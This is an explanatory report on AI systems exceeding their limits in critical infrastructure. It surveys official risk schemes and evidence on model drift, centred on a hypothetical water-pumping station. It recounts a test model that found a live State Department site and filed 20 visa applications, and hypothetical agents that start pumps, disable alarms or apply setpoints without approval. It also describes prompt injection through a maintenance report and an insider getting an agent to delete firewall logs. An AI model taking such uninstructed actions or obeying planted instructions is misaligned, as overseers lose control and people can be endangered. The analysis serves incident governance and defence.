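# Risks of AI Systems Operating Outside Intended Parameters in Critical Infrastructure

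## Industrial control systems, the AI used in them and the limits set for it

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power grids, waterworks and transport networks, whose failure would endanger a country's safety, health or economy. The companies and public bodies that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict faults, advise staff and, at some sites, adjust machinery. Each AI system's intended parameters are the limits people have set for it: the range of physical values the process must stay within, the conditions in which engineers have tested the model, and the tasks the operator has permitted. An AI system that goes outside these limits can cut off a public service or injure someone, even without an attacker.

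The United States counts sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, from dams and chemicals to financial services. All of them contain operational technology (OT). The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include factory control systems and the ventilation controls of an office block. OT once ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware. Operators have since connected much of it to their business networks and adopted ordinary computers and operating systems. These changes make OT data available to AI models and also give outside software a possible way in.

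### A control loop at a pumping station

A hypothetical drinking-water station pumps treated water into a tank that supplies a town. The water level must stay between 2.0 and 5.0 metres, because the tank overflows above 5.0 and air can enter the outlet pipe below 2.0. The tank has a floor area of 400 square metres, and the pumps deliver at most 300 cubic metres an hour. If the town draws Q cubic metres an hour while the pumps run at full power, the level changes by (300 − Q) ÷ 400 metres each hour.

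A control loop keeps the level where the operator wants it. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, in this case a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the target value, such as 4.0 metres. If the reading is too low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, the device that acts on the process, which here is the pump motor. The level rises, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

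Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next command. NIST distinguishes it from an open loop, in which established settings control the output, and from manual mode, in which people control everything. A timer that runs the pumps from ten at night until six, whatever the level, is an open loop. Loops can be nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint for an inner one. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

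The station's AI system works in the outer loop. It forecasts the town's demand, takes in the electricity tariff, and proposes a level setpoint for each hour of the next day to cut the electricity bill. This means filling the tank at night and letting the level fall while power is expensive. An operator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the PLC then runs the pumps. A separate low-level trip, with its own sensor and wiring, stops the outflow if the level falls below 2.0 metres.

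Real plants already work in a similar way. In *Green AI in Industry*, Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026) studied Veolia wastewater plants in France, where software from the start-up Purecontrol sends setpoints to the automation that runs the aeration blowers, which supply oxygen to the bacteria that break down pollutants. Too little air risks breaching the discharge limits, while too much only wastes electricity, so a plant with fixed rules keeps a generous margin of excess air. The software forecasts the incoming pollution and trims that margin. Over the first ten weeks, full-time AI control cut electricity use by 5.4% and spending on electricity by 8.2%, without worsening the quality of the treated water.

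That result is encouraging, but a system of this kind saves money partly by keeping smaller reserves. At the pumping station, a tank that stands at 2.6 metres instead of 4.0 holds 560 cubic metres less water in reserve. The scheme makes economic sense only if the forecast is good enough to make that reserve unnecessary.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue Model, which arranges equipment in levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the company's business computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI for each level, some established and some only potential. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

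Level 0 consists of the field devices, which at the pumping station are the level sensor and the pump motors. For AI, these devices mainly supply the data on which developers train models. Level 1 consists of local controllers such as the PLC. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies on the spot, balance loads or keep the process in a known safe state. A predictive model here is one that developers have trained on past measurements to output a number, such as tomorrow's water demand, or a category, such as "bearing worn".

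Level 2 covers supervision of a single process or production line. It includes the operator's screens and the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new setpoints. Predictive models at this level analyse SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers supervision of the whole site and includes a database of past readings, known as a historian. Models here estimate when a pump will need maintenance or recommend actions to the operator. The pumping station's cost-cutting system belongs at level 3.

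Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise and business networks, where CISA typically places AI agents and large language models (LLMs), which generate text in answer to a prompt. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, usually through tools such as a database query or a command line. At these levels, an agent might improve a maintenance workflow, or an AI system might analyse OT data together with business data, potentially using a copy exported from the plant.

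CISA describes two properties of AI that help explain this division of labour. Engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same input does not always produce the same output, and a controller that responded differently to identical readings would be very hard to test. AI systems may also fail to meet OT's strict timing requirements, which matters most when the AI takes part in control.

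The division describes typical practice, however, and may be loosening. Vendors now ship some OT devices with AI built in, so an operator can acquire AI at the lower levels by replacing old equipment. A few of these devices need an internet connection to work. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that plants and grids are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some early adopters are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security, and gives no figures, so the claim is better evidence that this shift is happening than of how widespread it is.

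An AI system's access determines what it can do to equipment more than its level does. Some systems only read data. For example, a model that flags a failing bearing from a pump's vibration data has no connection through which it could stop the pump. Other systems recommend actions, and a person decides whether to take them, as at the pumping station. Still others write setpoints or commands themselves. CISA urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note for planned guidance, covers the whole range, from plant monitoring and diagnostic assistants to autonomous vehicles and agents that respond to cyberattacks.

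One installation can move between these roles. Each French wastewater plant began under local rules, spent two or three months in a training phase in which Purecontrol set the thresholds centrally, and then moved to AI control. After that, the AI was in control only 58% of the time. Abitbol and colleagues attribute 46% of the hours when it was off to the plant withholding authorisation, 24% to Purecontrol's own team taking over, and 30% to connection failures.

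### How widely operators use AI

Adoption figures depend heavily on what a survey asks. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a summary of official statistics from data.europa.eu, reports that 34% of electricity and utility companies in the EU used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* puts the 2021 share at 9% for electricity, gas, steam, air conditioning and water supply. The two sector groupings may not match exactly, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. Both figures count any business use, so they include power companies that use AI only for tasks such as drafting marketing leaflets.

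Only about 4% of European utility and manufacturing firms used AI to automate workflows and decisions in 2025, according to Eurostat data that Abitbol and colleagues cite. Even this figure will include office work that doesn't involve operating physical equipment.

Surveys of OT staff suggest that AI is used mainly for monitoring. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a poll of nearly 700 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body. A third of their organisations were deploying AI or automation tools to cope with possible staff shortages, and the most common investment, at 42%, was real-time detection of threats and anomalies. The wording groups AI with other automation, which probably inflates the result. Vendor figures call for even more caution. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS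 Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a release about a survey the company co-sponsored, reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function.

Water utilities seem to be at an early stage of adopting AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, an older survey of 49 large US utilities, found that 12 had used some form of AI, in experimental, manual or partial ways. The American Water Works Association's more recent *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy governing the use of AI.

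None of these surveys counts the plants where AI changes equipment settings. The best evidence that it does so at many plants is the French deployment, which had reached more than 200 plants by July 2025. That deployment runs mostly on conventional machine learning: time-series methods, regression and neural networks that forecast inflow and pollution.

### Safety, security and the three kinds of limit

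In everyday speech "safety" and "security" overlap, but OT engineers keep them apart. CISA uses "safety" to mean functional safety, which concerns physical harm: whether the systems that protect people and property operate correctly. "Security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. (AI researchers often use "safety" far more broadly, for almost any harm that an AI system might cause.)

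Safety and security can fail separately at the pumping station. A thief who copies a year of tank readings has breached security, but the water still flows. If the AI system proposes a bad setpoint and an operator approves it, the town may lose its water without a security breach. An intruder who falsifies the level reading causes a security failure that can become a safety failure within hours. The two aims can also conflict. A login screen that locks after five idle minutes is good security practice, but it can delay an operator who needs the controls in an emergency. NIST treats safety as the overriding priority in operational technology (OT), and ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality.

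The low-level trip is a small safety instrumented system, a set of independent sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It protects the pipes by shutting off the town's supply, so people lose water even when the trip works perfectly.

The AI system has three kinds of limit. Its operating envelope is the range of physical values within which the process is safe, here 2.0 to 5.0 metres. Engineers derive this range from the plant's design. The system's region of validity is the range of conditions in which tests have shown the model's outputs to be reliable. Sheh and Stanley use nearly the same term in describing plant monitoring systems that operators check for changes "outside verified regions of validity". The system's authorised scope is the set of tasks, data, tools and actions that the operator has permitted. NIST recommends an equivalent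 rule for human users, who should have only the privileges their jobs require.

A system can exceed any one of these limits while staying within the other two. Suppose that on an ordinary summer evening the AI system forecasts a demand of 340 cubic metres an hour from 17:00 to 20:00 and proposes a setpoint of 2.6 metres. With the pumps at full power, the tank level should fall by 0.1 metres an hour and finish at 2.3 metres. The operator approves. Demand turns out to be 400 cubic metres an hour, and testing had shown that errors this large happen once or twice a year. The level now falls by 0.25 metres an hour and crosses 2.0 metres shortly before 19:30, when the trip stops the outflow. The process has left its operating envelope, although the conditions were familiar to the model and the system stayed within its permissions.

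Now suppose a bottling plant opens in the town and daily demand rises to 6,300 cubic metres, when no day in the training or test data exceeded 5,500. The model keeps producing forecasts that look no different from the old ones. For a week its errors cancel out by luck, and the tank level stays between 2.4 and 4.6 metres, where it should be. The system has sent only proposals, as permitted, but it is working outside its region of validity.

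A breach of authorised scope can look even more harmless. The contractor who installed the AI system gave its account write access to the PLC and forgot to remove it, and the software automatically applies any proposal left unanswered for an hour. The operator is busy and doesn't respond to a proposal to set the level to 3.5 metres, so the system makes the change itself. The forecast is sound and the value is sensible, but the system has changed a setting when it was authorised only to give advice.

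The tank's level sensor would detect the evening shortage but not the other two cases. Someone has to compare the model's inputs with the data from its tests to notice the effect of the bottling plant. The utility can notice the unapproved setpoint only if its log separates changes made by the AI system from those made by staff.

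## How official guidance defines and sorts the risks

Official bodies have published several lists of what can go wrong with AI in critical infrastructure, but none covers all three kinds of limit well. A small group of agencies wrote most of the lists, for different readers and purposes. Only the European Union's scheme is legally binding.

The US Department of Homeland Security made an early attempt to sort these risks in April 2024, in voluntary guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. It distinguished attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. An AI-written phishing email to a power company's staff is an attack that uses AI, while tampering with a grid operator's training data is an attack on an AI system. Failures of design and implementation include almost everything else, from a bad demand forecast at a pumping station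 to write access that a contractor forgot to remove. These failures share little beyond the absence of an attacker and need different repairs, and later guidance has mostly divided them into narrower categories.

### Ten risks in industrial plants

The December 2025 guide to AI in operational technology, from CISA and eight other agencies, lists ten risks for owners and operators to consider. The agencies say the list is not exhaustive, and following the guide is voluntary. BP and several sellers of network and security products contributed to the text.

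Four of the ten risks concern the model and its data. Data quality is a risk because a model's quality is limited by the readings it learned from, and good sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites. Model drift is a loss of accuracy as a plant's data become less like the training data, for instance after a change in the production process. Lack of explainability means engineers may not be able to tell why a model gave a particular output, which slows repairs and audits. Reliability covers wrong outputs, including hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements or data. The agencies judge that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

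Connecting AI to a plant creates three risks. The cybersecurity risk is that someone manipulates the AI's data, model or software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures. Interoperability problems arise when the AI system and older equipment use different protocols or data formats. Complexity is a risk because each added component gives engineers more to check when something fails.

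The other three concern people and organisations. False alarms from an AI system add to operators' mental load and can cause needless shutdowns. Dependency means operators miss whatever the AI misses and gradually lose the skill to run the plant without it. Regulatory compliance is a risk because the law may require an audit trail of AI decisions that is hard for the operator to produce.

CISA lists the ten risks in a flat table, with the likely effects on the plant beside each. The headings overlap a good deal because some are causes and others are consequences. For example, drift is one way for a model to become unreliable, and a lack of explainability is one reason compliance is difficult. An operator who used the headings to count incidents would count some twice.

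The list works better as a checklist for a utility considering buying an AI system. Two of the three cases at the pumping station fit it easily. The evening shortage is a reliability problem, and the bottling plant caused a form of drift. The unapproved setpoint is harder to place. The closest heading is cybersecurity, under which the agencies mention access control, but the setpoint resulted from a leftover permission and nobody had manipulated anything.

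### Five categories for AI agents

Permissions get much more attention in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cybersecurity agency and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in May 2026. It mainly concerns agents built on LLMs. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but they deal with agents in ordinary IT environments and refer readers to the December guide for the governance of AI in OT. Like that guide, it is advice and creates no legal duties. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

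- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals its identity and the access that goes with it.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in building or setting up a system, such as checking permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks are the ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one fault can spread.
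- Accountability risks arise when a system's architecture makes it hard to trace what caused an action.

The agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario, but some scenarios fit several categories. In the privilege scenario, a company gives an agent that approves purchases broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The scenario involves excessive privilege, but also problems from three other categories. The company reviewed the permissions only once, at deployment, which is a configuration fault. Other agents trust this one's output, which is a structural weakness. Because the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate, which is an accountability problem.

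The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an incident. Excessive privilege and poor configuration exist beforehand, while behaviour is what the agent does. Structure affects how far the damage spreads, and accountability concerns what investigators can find out afterwards. A single incident can belong to all five categories, so the scheme is a poor way to count incidents but a reasonable checklist for reviewing an agent before it goes live. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that the risks "can interact in unpredictable ways". They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out giving an agent write access to a pump controller.

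### Control incidents and near-misses

When something goes wrong, an organisation has to decide whether it counts as an incident and whom to tell. The US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) offered definitions for this purpose in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). The document refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are meant primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies add that some practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents, and these could include utilities.

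The practices followed a disclosure by the AI developer Anthropic, which Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had given a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A White House task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

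The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and it does not require harm. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be an agent at a waterworks trying to change a setpoint without authority and the controller rejecting the command.

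The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident. Anthropic had not told the model to use the live site, and it implicitly limited the task by supplying a practice copy. It is less clear whether the action was "significant". NIST and its partners advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores and leave common scores to future work, so for now two companies could classify the same event differently.

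An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Suppose an attacker hides a line in a contractor's maintenance report that instructs any AI reading it to switch off a pump, and an agent does so. This is called prompt injection. Under the October definition, the agent was following an instruction, so the event is not a control incident. The same applies if someone has deliberately built a backdoor into the model.

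The exclusion is probably there because the two kinds of event need different investigations. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find out who planted the text and how it reached the agent. An uninstructed action involves no intruder, so the operator has to find out why the agent went beyond its task and why the controls allowed it. The distinction can be hard to apply. Investigators can't call an action uninstructed until they have searched everything the agent read. A single incident could also include both kinds of event, for example if an agent follows a planted instruction to stop one pump and then, without further prompting, disables the alarm that reports the stoppage.

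NIST also separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, for which it has an older definition. A cybersecurity incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or breaches the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. Control incidents are distinguished by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, which is information or a system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

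A control incident can also happen entirely outside computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the manipulation of physical actuators. Actuators are included because an agent can endanger people without compromising any information. Suppose a utility permits an agent only to schedule pump inspections, but the agent uses a valid account to start a pump while a technician is working on it. The technician could lose a hand, even though no data has leaked and every record is accurate. A definition based on the agent's authorised scope covers this event, but one based on information might miss it. The boundary between the two definitions is unclear, though, because the event arguably also counts as a cybersecurity incident if the utility's acceptable-use policy bars agents from starting pumps.

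NIST staff had proposed a different division at a workshop in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Its examples of malfunction include hallucinations, specification gaming (meeting a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose) and operational failures in critical infrastructure. The category of AI-induced incidents is broader than that of control incidents because it includes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, but narrower because it requires harm. The 20 visa applications, which the State Department never processed, might therefore not qualify.

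### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The high-risk classes listed in Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, will have to meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Deployers, the organisations that use them, also have duties.

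The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. According to the amendment's preamble, systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no safety function.

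By that test, the pumping station's AI system has no safety function, since its purpose is to cut the electricity bill. The French software that trims aeration at wastewater plants probably has none either. The pumping station's system could still be high-risk under the part of the definition that concerns failure, because a series of bad setpoints could leave a hospital without water even if the low-level trip worked. A provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about this. Under certain conditions, a provider can also avoid high-risk status for a system on the Annex III list if the system poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment.

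The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on the outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
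- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" sets a high bar for infrastructure. When the pumping station's trip cuts off the town for an evening, the supply returns once the tank refills, so the event would probably count as serious only if someone were seriously harmed. An agent that opened the wrong valve and closed it again in time would have caused a control incident under the American definition but not a serious incident under the European one. Conversely, if a forecasting system stayed within its permissions but emptied a tank, and a patient died as a result, the incident would be serious but not a control incident.

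The definition of a serious incident has applied since February 2025, and the amendment left it unchanged. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that these rules, including those for critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had by then published only one harmonised standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management.

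The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that requires providers to report serious incidents, so on paper that duty has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Providers of AI for infrastructure therefore seem to have nothing to report under the Act until December 2027.

Many systems will remain outside the high-risk rules after December 2027, because a system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Factory machines are covered separately under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk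 AI that apply by 2 August 2028.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Issued by | Written for | Binding? | What decides the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of risk (April 2024) | US Department of Homeland Security | Infrastructure owners and operators | No | Whether there is an attack, and whether AI is its tool or its target |
| Ten OT risks (December 2025) | CISA and eight partner agencies | Infrastructure owners and operators | No | A mixture of causes and effects |
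| Five agent risks (May 2026) | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Organisations that build, supply or use agents | No | The aspect of the system under review |
| Two incident classes (May 2026) | Raunak and Cihon, as a proposal | Participants in a NIST workshop | No | Whether AI was attacked, or caused harm |
| Control incident and near-miss (October 2026) | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | No | Whether an agent exceeded its limits without instruction |
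| High-risk system and serious incident (2024, amended 2026) | European Union | Providers and deployers of AI | Yes; high-risk rules for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | The system's purpose or the effect of its failure; for incidents, the harm |

A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide is a useful test of these schemes. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to all devices and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Firewall logs record traffic into and out of a network, so the company has lost evidence of what the insider or anyone else may have done on the network.

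The agencies classify this case as a behaviour risk, with some justification, because their behaviour category includes the malicious exploitation of agents. But the agent did what it was asked to do, and it could delete the logs only because it had write access to them, which installing patches does not require. The same guide describes this pattern under privilege risks as a "confused deputy", in which a user with few privileges gets an agent with many to do something the user could not do directly. The classification could affect the fix, because a company that sees a behaviour problem may look for a better model when narrower permissions would have protected the logs with the existing one.

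The case also fits other headings in the guide. The system never checked whether the user was entitled to make the request, which is a configuration fault, and the loss of the logs makes it harder to establish what happened. In the December list, the case belongs under cybersecurity. The agencies give the right remedy there when they note that access control still applies to AI systems, but the heading also covers everything else an attacker might do to an AI system.

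Under the October definition, the deletion is a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident, because an adversarial source directed it. The same deletion could happen without an insider if an employee asked the agent only to install the patch and the agent deleted the firewall logs to make room on a full disk. That would probably be a control incident because no one instructed the deletion, but the excessive permission and the lost evidence would be the same. A company that counted only control incidents would therefore miss some of the evidence that its agents have too much access.

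The insider's request does not fit clearly into either of the two classes that Raunak and Cihon propose. They list prompt injection as an attack on AI but put malicious use under AI-induced incidents, and the insider was arguably doing both. Sean McGregor, the founder of a public database of AI incidents, suggested treating misuse as a security incident if the model was not supposed to carry out the request. That test is workable if the company has a rule about who may ask for what, but the agent's permissions in the scenario contained no such rule.

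The AI Act has little bearing on this case, because a patching agent is unlikely to be a safety component and missing logs alone are not a serious incident. The Act sets out a provider's legal duties and which physical harms must be reported to the authorities, but it does not help a company find an agent with too many permissions.

A utility can use the December list when deciding whether to put AI in a plant, and the five categories when reviewing an agent's set-up. The October definitions are the best basis for an internal incident log because they cover breaches of authorised scope before anyone is hurt, but they fit only some of the AI used in infrastructure. NIST and its partners describe agents as systems that typically include a generative model and tools for taking "a range of discretionary actions". The forecasting software at the pumping station does not fit that description. It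 was following a fixed rule about unanswered proposals when it changed the setpoint without approval, so the event probably falls outside the definition even though it bypassed human oversight. The French wastewater software, which is mostly conventional machine learning, would probably fall outside it too.

### Gaps in the guidance

NIST held its May workshop partly to find out whether existing incident guidance is sufficient. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups took part, and NIST published the resulting report (IR 8621) on 2 November 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Its list of future work indicates what participants found lacking. The tasks are to update NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, give model developers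 more help to prepare, monitor systems and collect evidence, share information about incidents, and divide responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users.

Unclear responsibilities could be especially troublesome for a utility, which may run an agent that a contractor built around another company's model. If that agent starts the wrong pump, the utility has the equipment records, the contractor may control the agent's settings, and only the developer can examine the model. The October practices, published shortly before the report, mainly address the developer's role. None of the items on NIST's list specifically concerns physical equipment.

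NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure is meant to deal more directly with such equipment. It was still at the concept stage when Sheh and Stanley described it on 7 April 2026. Their two-page note gives examples of trustworthy systems and lists aims, but it does not set out risk categories, incident definitions or specific practices. NIST was inviting operators to join a community of interest and comment on future drafts.

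The profile aims, in part, to harmonise definitions of key terms across AI, critical infrastructure and related fields. Sheh and Stanley also ask operators to report contradictions and ambiguities in the material they work with, and policies that need reinterpreting to make sense for AI in infrastructure. International technical standards have a similar gap. CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that current standards for AI are broadly designed for ordinary IT environments.

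## Models used outside the conditions they were trained for

CISA lists poor data, model drift and unreliable outputs as separate risks, but they are often stages of a single failure. A sensor or process changes, and the model's inputs stop resembling the data its developers used. The model is then operating outside its region of validity, but its outputs still look normal and often trigger no alarm, as happened after the bottling plant opened.

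### From sensor readings to a forecast

A flow meter on the pumping station's outlet pipe measures how much water the town draws. The SCADA system collects the readings, the historian stores them, and a short program totals them by the hour and fills any gaps. The demand model uses yesterday's total, the day of the week and the temperature forecast to predict demand for each hour of the next day. Its developers trained it on three years of records, adjusting its internal numbers until the forecasts came close to actual demand. The finished model is a fixed formula that returns a forecast for any input. The forecast is usually close if the training data contained many similar days, but otherwise it may be far from actual demand.

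Mistakes can enter before the data reach the model. In *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, Es Sellami, Taleb and colleagues (2026) examined the records of a full-scale drinking-water plant and found 58 monthly spreadsheets with 21 different column counts. A program that located each measurement by its column position could have read one variable as another without reporting an error. In a tidier workbook, a sheet labelled March 2024 contained data from March 2023.

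How a model behaves outside its training data depends on its type. A linear regression extends its straight line past the last data point, which may turn out roughly right. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which groups a new day with similar past days and returns their average, so it can't forecast above the highest value in its training data. When the bottling plant raises the town's daily demand to 6,300 cubic metres, a random forest trained only on days at or below 5,500 will forecast 5,500 at most, however long the new demand lasts.

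A model used outside the conditions it was trained for may give no sign in its output that anything is wrong. Many models return a single number with no range around it. Others add a range, but developers often set its width from the model's past errors under the old conditions. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) compared methods of forecasting the next day's electricity demand on two US grids. On the PJM grid, in the eastern United States, a standard regression model's ranges should have contained 90% of actual loads from 2019 to 2021 but contained 73.8%, even though Nikseresht retrained the model every year. A more elaborate model's ranges contained 91.6%, so this overconfidence is avoidable, but an operator has to test the ranges as well as the forecasts to find it.

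Forecast errors also tend to persist from one hour to the next, so they can add up in systems that store energy or water. Nikseresht calculated how much spare energy capacity a pumped-storage power plant needs to absorb forecast errors over a day. Treating each hour's error as independent left too little capacity on 36.7% of the days tested in New England and 57.5% in PJM. Allowing for persistence cut those figures to 4.1% and 8.5%. Errors can add up in the pumping station's tank too. With the pumps at full power, a forecast that is 20 cubic metres an hour too low for twelve hours leaves the level 0.6 metres below plan.

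### How conditions change

A recalibrated sensor can distort a model's results as badly as a broken one. In *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Buchberg and Nielsen (2025) trained models on the normal behaviour of Vestas wind turbines and compared each turbine's later output with the models' predictions. When the models used all available signals, including those from blade-load sensors, one typical turbine appeared to be improving. A random forest put the gain at 7 to 8%, although blades erode and turbines normally lose output with age. When the models used only wind speed and air temperature, the same turbine showed a slight loss. The researchers and Vestas suspect that technicians had re-adjusted the blade-load sensors several times.

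The misleading version had the lower average error in the reference year, at 4.9% against 6.6%. An engineer who chose between the two on that year's accuracy would have picked the misleading one and might then have delayed a blade repair.

Some contaminants react with chlorine, so an unexpected reading from a water utility's chlorine sensor can be a warning of contamination. But Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* that these sensors often become unreliable and need frequent calibration. An unexpected reading could therefore mean either polluted water or an ageing sensor.

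A process may change while every sensor works correctly. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,200 batches of a chemical product that Merck made over five years. During that time, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site. The material from the new site was supposedly equivalent, but its measured properties formed a clearly separate cluster. When the model that predicted product quality was not retrained, many of its errors were larger than the range between the product's upper and lower control limits.

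Rare events are difficult to model because the training data contain few or no examples of them. Grid operators struggled to model the lockdowns of early 2020 because they lacked earlier data, according to *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025). *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) tests load models on the winter of 2022–23, when French electricity demand fell 10% below its historical trend during the energy crisis. Developers can't fix this problem by collecting more data from normal periods, because five more normal winters would provide little information about demand in an energy crisis.

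Gradual drift is the hardest change to notice. Gao and colleagues attribute it to equipment wear, humidity and ageing materials, none of which has an obvious starting date. At the pumping station, a new housing estate that fills up over two years would have much the same effect.

### Evidence from plants in operation

Developers often test a model by training it on a random four-fifths of the historical records and comparing its predictions with the remaining fifth. This test is too easy for a plant that changes over time, because most of the test records are close in time to records in the training data.

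Es Sellami and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Their plant uses reverse osmosis, in which pumps force water through membranes that hold back salt. From 476 daily records between June 2022 and November 2023, they built models to predict the flow and the electrical conductivity of the water leaving the second stage. Conductivity indicates how much salt remains. They tested each model on a random fifth of the records, on the latest fifth, and on new data from April and May 2024. The random forest gave these results:

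| Test data | Flow: R² | Flow: error (m³/h) | Conductivity: R² | Conductivity: error (µS/cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.876 | 8.5 | 0.833 | 63 |
| Latest fifth | 0.042 | 8.2 | 0.118 | 86 |
| April–May 2024 | −1.173 | 11.1 | −0.918 | 219 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average of the test data, and negative for a model that does worse. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

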